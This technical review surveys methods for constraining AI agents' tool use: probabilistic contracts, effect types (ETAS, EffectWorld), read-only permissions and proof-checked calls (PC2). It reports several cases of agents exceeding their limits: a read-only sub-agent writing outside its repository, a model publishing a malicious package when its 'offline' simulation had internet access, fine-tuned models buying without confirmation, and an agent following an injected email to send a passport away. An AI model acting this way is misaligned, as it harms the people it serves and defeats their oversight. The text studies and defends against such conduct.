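Services go down and language models make mistakes, so it is often unrealistic to promise that a guarantee always holds. Delahaye and Caillaud let a component satisfy a contract with a certain probability. They show that if two components each satisfy their contracts with probability 0.9, the combined system satisfies the combined contract with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They can multiply the probabilities because they require the two components to have separate random inputs. A single agent's calls usually share a language model and a network, and often a database, so their failures may well be connected.

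Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue for arranging such contracts in three layers. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods.

The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a plan that would send the robot into a room during rest hours. The operational layer reads the sensors to check whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls how the robot moves and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees.

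The argument that a safe system needs all three layers rests on three premises:

- Someone must authorise a plan before it starts, because physical actions are generally irreversible.
- Nobody can confirm that the surroundings are suitable before the sensors have observed them.
- Nobody can confirm that a movement is safe before the movement is under way, because the path does not exist yet.

Each of the three checks needs information that becomes available at a different time, so a system with fewer than three separately certified stages must either skip a check or perform the checks in sequence inside a single component.

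This last possibility weakens the conclusion. A single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings, then the movement would meet all three premises. Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, and object that outsiders can't audit the stages separately. Their objection is a reasonable argument for making the boundaries visible, but that is a weaker claim than saying a single layer cannot work.

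The premises also fit robots better than software agents. A refund agent has no path through a corridor, so the third premise barely applies. Many database changes can be reversed before they take effect, so the first premise applies less strongly. Bensalem and colleagues dismiss worst-case limits as too restrictive, but a fixed limit of $42 may work well for a refund agent.

Their arithmetic also needs care. If the three layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not the failures are independent. For their illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this lower bound is 0.77.

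The paper then adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The result, 0.830, is an upper bound, though the paper presents it as a better lower bound. A run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so the formula counts it as safe. The exact figure calculated from the same inputs is 0.826, which is below the supposed lower bound. A further calculation, also labelled exact, gives 0.857, which means that the illustrative inputs contradict one another. These errors do not affect the argument about stages, but an operator who relied on 0.830 would overstate the system's safety.

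### Two hundred calls

The formula that gave 0.77 is a case of the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures. It extends easily to a long run. Suppose an agent makes at most 200 calls, and each call has a probability of at most 0.001 of breaking its contract. Then

P(at least one call breaks its contract) ≤ 200 × 0.001 = 0.2

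and the probability that every call keeps its contract is at least 0.8.

Independence is unnecessary, as an example with 1,000 runs shows. If each of the 200 positions in the log fails exactly once across those runs, there are 200 failures in total. At worst, each falls in a different run, which leaves 800 clean runs. If several fall in the same run, more than 800 are clean. Assuming independence would gain very little here, because it would raise the minimum probability of a clean run only from 0.8 to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82.

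The bound weakens as runs get longer, and at 1,000 calls it guarantees nothing. The operator therefore needs to cap the number of calls, and a monitor such as ContrAgent can enforce that cap.

A call breaks an assume-guarantee contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, so the 0.2 does not include runs in which the assumption fails. The probability of those runs must be added separately. If the policy service breaks its assumption in at most 5% of runs, the probability that every guarantee holds is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75.

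The figure of 0.001 is also hard to establish. Supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, even if the tests are independent and run under the same conditions as real use. Real use may differ, especially if an attacker can steer the agent towards the inputs on which a tool fails. Bensalem and colleagues add that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which rules out the standard statistical methods, and that the operator must re-estimate the probabilities after every change of model.

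A small failure probability reasonably describes a network fault or an occasional mistake, but not a contract that is wrong. The deletion tool that wipes the copies on its own disk breaks its contract every time such a copy exists. Its failure probability is then 1, and the bound falls to zero after a single call.

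## ETAS and EffectWorld: tools labelled by type of effect

A full contract takes work to write, and any clause in it may be wrong. An effect type is much shorter because it only labels the kind of effect an operation can have. A compiler checks this label before the program runs, or a monitor reads it while the program runs.

Here is a small function that sends a customer a reminder, in the notation of a language called ETAS:

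```
flow remind(address: string) -> unit ![Mail.send] {
    perform Mail.send(address, "Your invoice is overdue.");
}
```

An ordinary type would show only that remind takes a piece of text and returns nothing of interest ("unit"). A function that does nothing could have the same type. The effect type, which comes after the exclamation mark, shows that calling remind may send mail.

A function inherits the effect labels of the functions it calls. If a function reads the customer database and then calls remind, its effect type is ![Database.read, Mail.send]. If its author declares only ![Database.read], the compiler rejects the program, even if the author didn't know that remind sends mail.

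In terms of the backup example, an effect type covers only what a call may change. It has no precondition and doesn't guarantee that the mail goes out. As with the delete list in STRIPS, a label can safely list too many changes but not too few.

### Requests that a handler cannot hide

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies effect types to whole agent systems. One incident it cites involved OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A sub-agent with a read-only review task called an image generator, which saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository was unchanged, so anyone who checked only there would have concluded that the sub-agent had only read files.

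Their main example is a workflow that asks a person to approve a software patch and then applies it. The backup agent gives a program of the same shape:

```
spec BackupFirst = Backup.copy >> Live.delete;

flow tidy(r: Record) -> unit ![Backup.copy, Live.delete] ~ BackupFirst {
    if perform Backup.copy(r) { perform Live.delete(r); }
}

let DryRun = handler { Live.delete(r) => { resume; } };
```

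A program uses "perform" to request an operation from the host, the trusted software that carries it out. Here tidy requests the deletion only after Backup.copy returns true, which means the backup worked. BackupFirst is a rule about order, and the ~ sign attaches it to tidy.

DryRun is a handler, a piece of code that intercepts a request and answers it locally. If a programmer runs tidy(r) with DryRun, the backup really happens, but DryRun intercepts the deletion request and lets the program continue as if the host had deleted the record.

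The compiler records two descriptions of what a piece of code can do. The escaping effects are the operations that may get past every handler and reach the host. The request summary describes the possible sequences of requests, including requests that a handler catches.

| | Escaping effects | Request summary |
|---|---|---|
| tidy(r) | backup, delete | a backup, then possibly a deletion |
| tidy(r) with DryRun | backup | the same, though the run may stop early |

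Earlier languages with handlers, such as Koka, record only the effects that escape, so a handled operation disappears from the type. This is fine if we only want to know what reaches the host. But suppose a reporting workflow is restricted to reading, and a programmer adds a deletion under the DryRun handler. The deletion doesn't escape, so a check of escaping effects would accept the change. If somebody later removes the handler to go live, the workflow starts deleting records. In ETAS, the handler can change what a request does, but the request stays in the summary, so the read-only rule forbids it.

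Users can also be wrong about whether a simulation is sealed, but a rule about requests applies either way. Tan and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported, in which Claude Mythos 5 was told it was working in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to the public Python Package Index.

### What the compiler settles and what it leaves to a monitor

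An ETAS rule can allow operations, forbid them, or require one kind to come before another. Anything a rule doesn't mention is forbidden. If b is a backup request and d is a deletion request, BackupFirst therefore permits the empty sequence and every sequence of b's and d's that begins with b.

The compiler turns the rule into a small monitor that reads one request at a time:

| Current state | After b | After d |
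|---|---|---|
| no backup requested yet | backup requested | rejected |
| backup requested | backup requested | backup requested |

It then runs every sequence in the request summary through this monitor, before the program itself runs. There are three possible outcomes:

- No sequence ends in rejection. For tidy, the sequences are b and bd, which both pass, so the compiler has proved the rule and can leave the monitor out.
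- Every sequence ends in rejection. If a programmer swaps the two steps of tidy, the only sequence is db, and the compiler refuses the program.
- Some sequences pass and some fail. If one branch of the program requests bd and another db, the compiler accepts the program but keeps the monitor, which stops the run at the first forbidden request.

An agent whose language model freely chooses between backup and deletion at each step falls under the third outcome, because its summary contains every possible order. ETAS then enforces the rule during the run, much as ContrAgent does. Proof in advance is possible when ordinary code fixes the order of the calls.

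BackupFirst is weaker than the operator's rule in the backup proof, which required a successful backup of the same record. The monitor reads only the names of operations, so it would accept a backup of invoice 16 followed by a deletion of invoice 17. It would also accept a version of tidy that ignored a failed backup and deleted the record anyway. Tan and colleagues' own rule has the same limit, since it requires the program to ask for approval but doesn't check whether anyone gave it. The program's "if" tests the answer, and the host makes a separate permission check with access to the arguments and earlier events. An operator could compare record numbers in that check, but the compiler doesn't analyse it.

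### The theorems and their premises

Tan and colleagues prove five theorems and two supporting lemmas about a simplified core of the language. All of them assume that the declarations and rules are well formed, that every outside action goes through the host's checks, and that the host's basic operations have no effects beyond those they report. In words, the results are:

- Preservation: when a well-typed program takes a step, what remains has the same type or is an error that ends the run. This also assumes that the host returns values of the declared types.
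- Progress: a well-typed program has finished, has stopped with an error, or can take another step. This assumes that every permitted host operation either returns a result or fails, which excludes a call that hangs forever.
- Effect and request soundness: in any finite run, the requests that pass the monitor form the beginning of some sequence in the summary, and every operation that the host completes is among the escaping effects.
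- Monitor correctness (a lemma): the monitor accepts exactly the sequences that the rule permits.
- Abstract checking (a lemma): if the compiler finds no route to rejection, the monitor accepts every sequence in the summary and every beginning of one.
- Rule safety: every finite run under the monitor obeys the rule. If the compiler proved the rule in advance, removing the monitor changes no successful run and lets no forbidden request through, provided later compilation steps keep the code within its summary.
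- Persistence: the record of a handled operation always has the request immediately before it, and nothing later deletes either entry. A handler also can't cause an outside action that skips the usual checks.

Under the soundness theorem, an operation counts as completed only if the host reports success. To find out which records may be gone, an operator should therefore count the requests, as in the backup proof.

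The proofs are on paper. Tan and colleagues also compared 384 rules with a separate program that checks sequences directly, and for every rule the two methods agreed on all 1,093 sequences of up to six requests.

The evidence from running code is more limited. In one test of six small programs, the compiler accepted the two correct ones, including one with a dry run. It rejected the other four: one without an approval request, one with the approval after the write, one with a handled write under a read-only rule, and one with an undeclared write. The program with the handled write shows a small gap between the theory and the compiler. The formal definition would accept it with a monitor, because a handler might end the run before the write. The compiler rejected it because the write request was certain to occur.

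A second test used part of a coding agent called Nomo. In ten scripted scenarios, handlers supplied all 19 answers that would normally come from the language model and the tools, and the agent finished or refused as expected each time. These tests show that the checks work on cases their designers chose, but no live model was trying to get round the rules.

The remaining experiments measure running time, token use and accuracy. Compiler optimisations cut running time by 23.2% across 26 synthetic workflows, and trimming what the model reads cut input tokens by 67.8% across 12. In another experiment, the code around a question-answering agent went through five rounds of self-revision, and accuracy on 256 financial questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. The compiler rechecks each revision against fixed rules. This is a promising use of effect types, but Tan and colleagues do not report how many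 revisions the compiler rejected.

### EffectWorld: four labels and their rules of conduct

Few agents run on a language like ETAS. It takes less work to label existing tools and derive general rules from the labels. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated world in which every tool has one of four labels.

| Effect | What a call does | Example | Rule of conduct |
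|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes from its arguments alone | work out the date of "next Friday" | skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | looks at data without changing it | list emails | don't repeat it unless something has been written since |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move a meeting | read the data first |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | send an email, pay for an order | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

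The boundary between the "write" and "destructive" labels depends on consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which records whether calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order twice is harmless, but creating a meeting twice puts two meetings in the calendar. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Jiapeng Li in which frontier agents made this mistake, repeating a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

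The third part of the declaration is a footprint, a list of the resources the tool reads and writes. The tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes event:{event_id}, with the event number filled in at each call. The search tool reads event:\*, which means any event.

A program can use these declarations to replay a call log and check whether it is "effect-safe", without a separate test for each tool. In an effect-safe log, the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and the agent read the relevant data before each write. A second program can use the footprints to find wasted calls, such as a repeated read with no write to the same resource in between. It cut every deliberately wasteful plan in EffectWorld to the optimal number of calls, lowering the average from 4.52 calls per task to 2.11.

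### Does a model behave better if it sees the labels?

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned small language models on conversations from an office assistant with 18 tools for calendars, email and tasks. They then tested the models on an online shop whose 17 tools were not in the training data. As in the office, an agent in the shop should ask before it buys, cancels or refunds anything.

In most of the training, the labels helped to check and score the conversations, but the model did not see them. It received the rules in words, such as "confirm before any irreversible action", and had to work out which tools were irreversible. The main results, including a rise in completed office tasks from 53% to 99% for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, are therefore not evidence that models use labels.

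One version of the training did show the labels. It wrote each tool's effect and idempotence into the tool's description, and in a third of the office conversations it also gave the tools different names, so that the model would not simply learn to ask before calling anything named "send_email". These are the results on the 547 shop tasks:

| | Original Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned, labels hidden | Fine-tuned, labels shown |
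|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Destructive calls without confirmation | 7 | 24 | 19 |
| Tasks in which something outside the goal changed | 2.2% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

Showing the labels reduced unconfirmed destructive calls from 24 to 19, but the difference in safety violations per task was not statistically significant. On the 28 tasks that involved buying something, the model bought after a confirmation in 50% with the labels, up from 32% without them. The original model, before fine-tuning, completed 75% of those tasks. So fine-tuning on office tools weakened the model's existing habit of asking before purchases, and the labels only partly restored it.

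The cause of even this small improvement is unclear because the labels and the new names came together. Kovalenko and Redchych report no test of the original model with the labels, which would be the simplest way to find out whether labels help without training. Each of these versions comes from a single training run, and no model in the study has more than four billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models. The simulated user also approves every proposal it recognises, even one about the wrong item, so a confirmed call is not necessarily correct.

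The same loss of caution appeared in three other small models. They made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop without fine-tuning, and 45, 6 and 39 with fine-tuning and the labels hidden. But before fine-tuning, these models completed only 8–14% of the shop tasks, so they had few opportunities to buy anything by mistake.

An operator can use a program outside the model to read the label and hold back every destructive call until the user confirms, whatever the model has learned. This check works just as well on new tools, as long as their labels are correct.

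### What a label leaves out

Labelling a tool takes little work. Someone chooses one of four effects, sets one flag and writes a footprint. A single rule, such as "confirm before any destructive call", then covers a calendar, a shop and any tool the operator adds later.

Labelling tools by type of effect loses detail, since "write" does not specify what the tool writes. Correcting a typo on an invoice and changing its total from $900 to $0 are both writes, and they have the same footprint, because a footprint identifies the invoice but not the change. Enforcing a rule that caps refunds at $42 requires checking the amount, which neither the effect nor the footprint restricts.

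Suppose we label the deletion tool from the backup example as destructive and idempotent, with the footprint live:{r}. The agent reads invoice 17, the user confirms the deletion, and the agent calls the tool once. This log is effect-safe. If the copies are on the same disk, the deletion also destroys the copy of invoice 17. The label "destructive" is correct whether or not the copies survive. Only the footprint is wrong in that case, because it should also include copy:{r}. The replay program doesn't detect the error because it takes footprints as given.

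ETAS has the same weak point at its lowest level. The compiler works out the effects of tidy from those of Backup.copy and Live.delete, so a programmer can build hundreds of workflows from a few basic operations without labelling each one by hand. But Live.delete is only a name that somebody declared. If the deletion also wipes the copies, it has an unreported effect, which violates a premise of the theorems. We then have a proof about which operations the program requested, but no guarantee that the copies survive.

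### Read-only by declaration and by enforcement

Suppose a tool called list_invoices is labelled "read", but its author has added a line of code that deletes expired invoices while the tool builds the list. If the label is only a declaration, like the readOnlyHint field that some tool servers fill in, nothing checks it against the code, so the line goes unnoticed.

A compiler can make that connection. *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds read-only permissions to Scala, a general-purpose programming language. The type of a reference to a buffer (an area of memory) records whether code may write through it. Code can use a read-only reference to call the buffer's reading methods, but the compiler rejects any call that writes through it. A programmer may pass a read-write reference where a function expects a read-only one, but not the reverse, so a function can't give itself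 more access than it received. A function's type also shows which references it uses and whether it only reads them.

If list_invoices receives the invoices through a read-only reference to memory, the line that removes expired ones doesn't compile. The permission restricts only the code that holds this reference, so other code with a read-write reference can still change the same invoices.

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem they call immutability. If a complete, well-typed program uses its references only for reading, then after any run that finishes, every memory cell that existed at the start is still allocated and unchanged. The program may still create and change new cells. Xu and colleagues checked the proof for a core language with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and proved on paper that programs in the full language translate into the core language.

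ETAS also rejects a tool whose code requests an undeclared operation, so it would catch the extra line if that line requested Database.delete. Capybara's mathematical model defines what its basic operations, reading and writing a memory cell, do, so the theorem can state that the cell's contents stay the same, but the model of ETAS doesn't define what Database.delete does to a database.

Most agent tools change things outside the program's own memory, where Capybara's theorem does not apply. Suppose list_invoices holds a connection to a remote database, and the connection has a method query(text) that its author has classed as reading. The tool can send "DELETE FROM invoices" through that method. This deletes the invoices on the server but need not change any memory cell that existed at the start. To prevent this, the database server would have to refuse deletions from the tool's account,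 and the operator would then depend on whoever set up that account's access rights.

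## Proof-Carrying Contracts: when checked calls imply a safe world

An effect label doesn't show what a remote service does with a request. Ciliberto and colleagues include such services in their proof. They use separate symbols for the model state and the world, and identify the conditions under which a conclusion about the model state also holds in the world. Their system, PC2, runs a tool call only if the agent supplies a proof that the call follows a set of agreed rules.

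*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider programme in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world that should cover every relevant effect. PC2 applies this programme to individual tool calls.

### A three-night trip

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. The two sides therefore sign a contract with clauses that must hold at every instant:

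- The agent commits at most 2000 EUR, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

"Contract" here means the agreement between the family and the agency. Each tool has its own effect contract, which Ciliberto and colleagues call a transition model.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport, the payment credentials and a 300 EUR fee for the agency. The agent reasons and calls tools as usual, but it attaches a proof in Lean to each call. The Airlock writes the statement that needs proving, checks the agent's proof of it, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message.

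In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement is false and the proof fails. The agent requests a rating from a language model that both sides chose in advance, and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has stored the first answer and returns it. Later, the agent reads an email with an instruction to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, but the call fails because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock applies these checks without needing to recognise the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

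### What a call must prove

A tool in PC2 consists of a set of permitted inputs, an execution routine (the code that runs) and a relation D. For an input i and model states s and s′, D(i, s, s′) means that the tool's model allows the state to be s′ at some moment while the tool runs on i from s. D has to allow for intermediate states and for changes other people make during the run, such as new mail or a new price.

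For the tool that sends a document, D allows two states, one in which the record of disclosures is unchanged and one in which it also contains this document and this recipient. D allows both even if delivery fails, because a failed delivery may still have disclosed part of the document.

Let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in s. Let View(s) be the part of s that the agent can see, since some of it, such as the contents of the passport, stays hidden. If the agent sees v, a call with input i must meet this obligation:

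for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
∃s′ D(i, s, s′) and ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

An active state is one in which the contract is in force, ∃ means "there is some", and ∀ means "for every". In words, whatever the hidden part of the state is, D admits at least one state, and every state it admits satisfies the clauses.

When the agent can see that it has already committed b euros, the obligation for a payment of up to q euros reduces to b + q ≤ 2000. If the agent could not see b, it would have to prove this inequality for every b up to 2000, and no payment would pass.

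D must admit at least one state, because otherwise the Airlock could run a call whose effects nobody had described. Suppose the author of the payment tool modelled only payments in euros. D then admits no state for a payment of 5000 dollars. "Every state that D admits keeps the clauses" is true because there are no states to check, so that condition alone would let the call run. The requirement makes the obligation false, and the Airlock does not run the call.

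The same requirement means that a precondition blocks a call until the agent proves it holds. For the tool that pays the agency's fee, D includes only states in which the records show a visa and hotel bookings for all three nights, so the agent cannot collect the fee without proving that the records show both.

PC2 accepts a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, which fits the 2000 EUR budget. A fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 EUR per night, would be simpler and would keep three nights within budget, but it would reject this plan. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for given tool models and a given view, no safe rule can accept a call that the obligation rejects.

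The world keeps changing while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs its own control steps between calls. Each step can wait, correct the state or close the contract. Each proof covers a stated number of these steps, and the request expires if more have passed.

Control must act early. Suppose a cloud computing budget is 2000 EUR, and the running jobs cost up to 6 EUR a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop. The clause must then keep 30 EUR in reserve for the shutdown. If the control step waits 10 minutes at a time, it may begin a wait only if the bill is at most 2000 − 6 × 15 = 1910 EUR, which covers the 10-minute wait and the 5-minute shutdown.

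### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

Everything so far concerns the model state. Let w stand for the world, which includes the hotels' actual charges and reservations, and let ρ(w, s) mean that s is a true description of w. A true description may be cautious. For example, if the ledger total is defined only as an upper limit, a total of 900 EUR truly describes a world in which the hotels have charged 700 EUR.

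D records what the model allows, so we also need symbols for what really happens. Let E(i, s, s′) mean that a real run of the tool from s can pass through s′. Let Ê(i, w, s, w′, s′) mean that a real run starting in world w and model state s can pass through w′ and s′ together. The conditions are:

- Coverage: E(i, s, s′) ⇒ D(i, s, s′). Every change to the model state that can really occur is one that D admits.
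- Fidelity: ρ(w, s) and Ê(i, w, s, w′, s′) ⇒ ρ(w′, s′). If the model state describes the world when a tool starts, it does so throughout the run.
- Adequacy: ρ(w, s) and C(s) ⇒ Safe(w). Any world that a compliant state truly describes is safe.

Coverage and fidelity need to hold only for calls on which D admits at least one state, since the Airlock rejects all other calls. Fidelity also requires the control step that starts the contract to give it a true description at the start.

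The theorem also assumes that the proof checker accepts only true statements, the Airlock runs as specified, its control steps keep the clauses, and the agent can act only through the Airlock. Together, the theorem's premises imply that Safe(w) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests.

The proof is an induction over the operations that the Airlock runs. The claim is that C(s) and ρ(w, s) hold at every instant.

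1. At the start, the control step puts the contract in force only in a state that keeps the clauses and describes the world.
2. Suppose both claims hold when a call begins. The checker accepted a proof of the obligation, so the obligation is true, and every state that D admits keeps the clauses. By coverage, the real state never leaves D during the call, so C holds throughout.
3. By fidelity, the state also describes the world throughout the call.
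4. For a control step, a proof that the Airlock checks once, before the contract starts, takes the place of the agent's proof.
5. Each operation ends in the state in which the next one begins, so both claims hold at every instant. Adequacy then gives Safe(w).

The backup proof has the same structure. Its model state is the log, its clause is the operator's rule, and ρ is the invariant linking the log to the world. The induction establishes fidelity, and the chain of inclusions establishes adequacy. Fidelity fails when the deletion tool also wipes the copies on its disk.

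### Three ways to overspend by 25 euros

A 25 EUR fee can make any one of the conditions fail while the others hold. Suppose the ledger total is 1500 EUR and the hotels have charged all of it. The agent proves that it may pay another 500 EUR, since 1500 + 500 = 2000.

| Condition that fails | What happens to the fee | Ledger | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The routine adds it to the ledger entry and to the payment, but D admits only an entry of 500 | 2025 | 2025 |
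| Fidelity | The provider charges it on top of the agreed limit of 500 | 2000 | 2025 |
| Adequacy | The parties defined ledger entries as limits on prices before fees | 2000 | 2025 |

The family loses the same amount in each case, but a different part of the argument still holds. If adequacy fails, the ledger is compliant and true, but the contract contains a mistake that auditing the provider cannot reveal. If fidelity fails, the ledger is compliant but false. It still lists every payment the agent ordered, so the family can compare it with the provider's statement.

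If coverage fails, the ledger shows the overspend, but further overspending can follow. The obligation applies only to states that match the agent's view and satisfy the clauses. Once the agent sees a total of 2025 EUR, no such state exists, so any further payment has a trivial proof, as does the agency's fee. In the control design that Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate, the control step intervenes only in states that still satisfy the clauses, so here it would wait. A control step that closes the contract whenever the ledger exceeds the budget would remove this danger, because control runs again before the next call.

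### The payment ledger

The Airlock keeps a ledger of payment orders to bring fees and late charges within the 2000 EUR. Each entry has an identifier, a payee and a limit that includes fees. The Airlock adds the entry before it asks the payment provider to issue the order. If the request times out, the Airlock retries with the same identifier, and the provider treats both requests as one.

Here is a possible run, with amounts in euros.

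| Event | Ledger | Charged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays hotel A up to 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Hotel A charges 860 plus a fee of 25 | 900 | 885 |
| The agent pays hotel B up to 500, and the Airlock retries after a timeout | 1400 | 885 |
| The agent pays hotel C up to 500 | 1900 | 885 |
| The agent requests a tour for up to 150, but 1900 + 150 > 2000 | 1900 | 885 |
| Hotel B charges 480 plus a fee of 20 | 1900 | 1385 |
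| The contract closes | 1900 | 1385 |
| Two weeks later, hotel C charges 500 | 1900 | 1885 |

Suppose the ledger instead counted only the charges that had already arrived. Just before the contract closes, it would show 1385 EUR, and the agent could spend another 600 EUR on tours. Hotel C's late charge would then bring the total to 2485 EUR.

For each payment order j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit that the provider has issued and a the amount charged so far. The ledger describes the world if, for every j,

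aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

The clause requires the sum of all rⱼ to be at most 2000. Adding the inequalities shows that the total charged is also at most 2000, which proves adequacy.

Fidelity depends on two conditions. The reservation discipline requires that only the Airlock can order payments, that it records each one before ordering it, and that nobody removes or lowers an entry. The service condition requires that the provider never lets charges exceed an order's limit and never accepts a charge without an order. If both conditions still hold after the contract closes, and nobody can issue new orders, the ledger still limits the charges that arrive later, even though the Airlock is no longer running.

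The ledger can tie up money that nobody will spend. If hotel C cancels, its 500 EUR stays in the ledger because this design has no rule for releasing it.

### Payment cards that exceed their limits

The developers of the Airlock can verify their own routine, but the service condition concerns another company's product, and ordinary payment cards can violate it. According to Airwallex's documentation, *Handle Overcaptures*, the amount a merchant collects can exceed the card's spend limit, by up to 15% for some purchases. Stripe's *Enable overcapture* describes a feature that lets merchants collect more than the customer authorised, within bounds that depend on the card network, the country and the type of merchant.

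Ciliberto and colleagues remedy this by recording the limit plus the tolerance. If the 15% applied to all three hotels, the entries for hotels A and B would be 1035 and 575 EUR. That leaves 390 EUR for hotel C, which covers a limit of only about 339 EUR plus the tolerance, so the agent could not book it at 500 EUR.

No tolerance covers a charge that has no ledger entry. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page for cards that run on Stripe, explains that merchants sometimes collect money after a card is declined or without any authorisation. Loading only 2000 EUR onto the card would not cap the spending, because the balance can go below zero. The cardholder can dispute the charge afterwards, but by then the family has exceeded its budget. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest single-use virtual cards as one way to issue payment orders, but a card that allows such charges would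 not meet their service condition.

A tolerance that only some merchants can use also matters more when the agent is hostile. The theorem covers any sequence of requests, so its premises must hold for every merchant the agent can choose. An agent that works for the agency could choose the merchants whose charges are most likely to exceed the limit.

### What a booking confirmation proves

The 2000 EUR clause requires that something bad never happens, but the agency's fee depends on something good having happened. The fee therefore needs a second form of adequacy: if the model state describes the world and shows that the agent has reached the goal, then the agent has reached it in the world.

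A confirmation from the booking service can mean that the service issued it, or that the hotel is still holding the room. The service's digital signature supports the first meaning, but the second also depends on the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore treat a confirmation as a promise with an expiry time, and assume that the hotel holds the room until then.

Suppose the hotel promises to hold a room until 18:00. If the agent read the clock at 17:59, it cannot use that reading to claim its fee, because the payment may start at 18:01. The proof needs an upper limit on when payment starts.

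If the premises hold, the rooms and the visa are in place when the fee payment begins. The theorem does not guarantee that the payment goes through or that the hotel won't cancel the next day. If the agent hasn't started to collect the fee in time, the control step closes the contract and begins a refund no later than the deadline, 30 days after signing.

### Combining payments and bookings

To avoid writing all of this afresh for each contract, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable capability modules. A module describes part of the world, part of the model state, the relation ρ between them, and a set of tools. It also has an "idle" tool, which describes what can change while none of the module's other tools is running.

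The idle tool matters because services run concurrently. Suppose hotel A receives a payment order for up to 900 EUR on Monday and may charge it at any time. On Tuesday, the agent calls the tool that books hotel C, which takes 20 seconds. While it runs, hotel A charges 885 EUR. Any proof that assumed a constant account balance during a booking would be wrong, even though the booking tool didn't cause the charge. The payment module's idle tool therefore keeps the ledger fixed but allows charges under earlier orders.

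A booking in the combined system is a pair of tools, book and idle-pay, that run together. The combined D admits a change if book admits the booking half and idle-pay admits the payment half. This is justified only if the tools are compatible. With subscript 1 for the booking half and 2 for the payment half, the condition is:

Ê of the pair (i, w, s, w′, s′) ⇒ Ê of book (i₁, w₁, s₁, w₁′, s₁′) and Ê of idle-pay (i₂, w₂, s₂, w₂′, s₂′)

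In words, running the two together must not cause any change that the separate modules don't already allow for.

Suppose the booking service has stored the family's card and takes a 150 EUR deposit with each booking, but the ledger has no entry for the deposit. The payment module's proof is correct for an account that only the Airlock can use, and the booking module's is correct for bookings. But when the ledger total is 1900 EUR, charges can reach 2050 EUR, because the two services share a bank account even though the modules share no variables. The booking tool would have to reserve the deposit in the ledger first to repair the combination.

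Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if every module has coverage and fidelity, and every combined tool is compatible, then the whole system has coverage and fidelity. Developers can therefore reuse the proofs about payments and bookings, but they have to check compatibility for each new combination.

Adequacy does not carry over in this way. If the agent can pay through two providers and each ledger has its own limit of 2000 EUR, the family can lose 4000 EUR. The clause must limit the total across both ledgers. Refund tools that draw on the same account need a joint limit for the same reason.

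Adding new records to a module also requires care, because an outside event can make a record false without anyone changing it. Suppose a developer adds a list that matches each payment to its booking. If the hotel cancels, an entry that means "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false, while one that means "the service issued this confirmation" stays true.

These results cover one agent under one contract, with modules that describe separate resources. Ciliberto and colleagues point to other methods, such as separation logic, for modules that share resources, and leave multi-agent systems to a second paper.

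### Who answers for each assumption

Before signing, the parties are supposed to draw up an assurance case, a tree that traces each premise of the theorem down to the evidence for it. Each condition gets one or more of four labels: proof, assigned responsibility, mitigation (such as testing or monitoring) and accepted risk. In the travel example, the work could be divided like this:

| Condition | Who supports it | How |
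|---|---|---|
| The routine records each payment before ordering it | the routine's developer | a proof about the code |
| Only the Airlock can order payments | the Airlock's operator and the payment provider | a check of access rights |
| Charges stay within each order's limit | the payment provider | a commitment, with tests or monitoring |
| The booking service sends only replies that its specification permits | the booking service | verification or tests |
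| The hotel holds the room until the confirmation expires | the hotel | a commitment |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | the Airlock's provider | the design of the sandbox |
| The contract protects what the parties care about | the family and the agency | review, with any remaining gaps as accepted risk |

A claim of fidelity can be labeled "proof" because someone derived it from the conditions below it in the tree, even if one of those conditions is only a hotel's promise. The tree shows these dependencies, so if the payment provider changes its access rules, for example, the parties can find every contract whose argument relied on the old ones.

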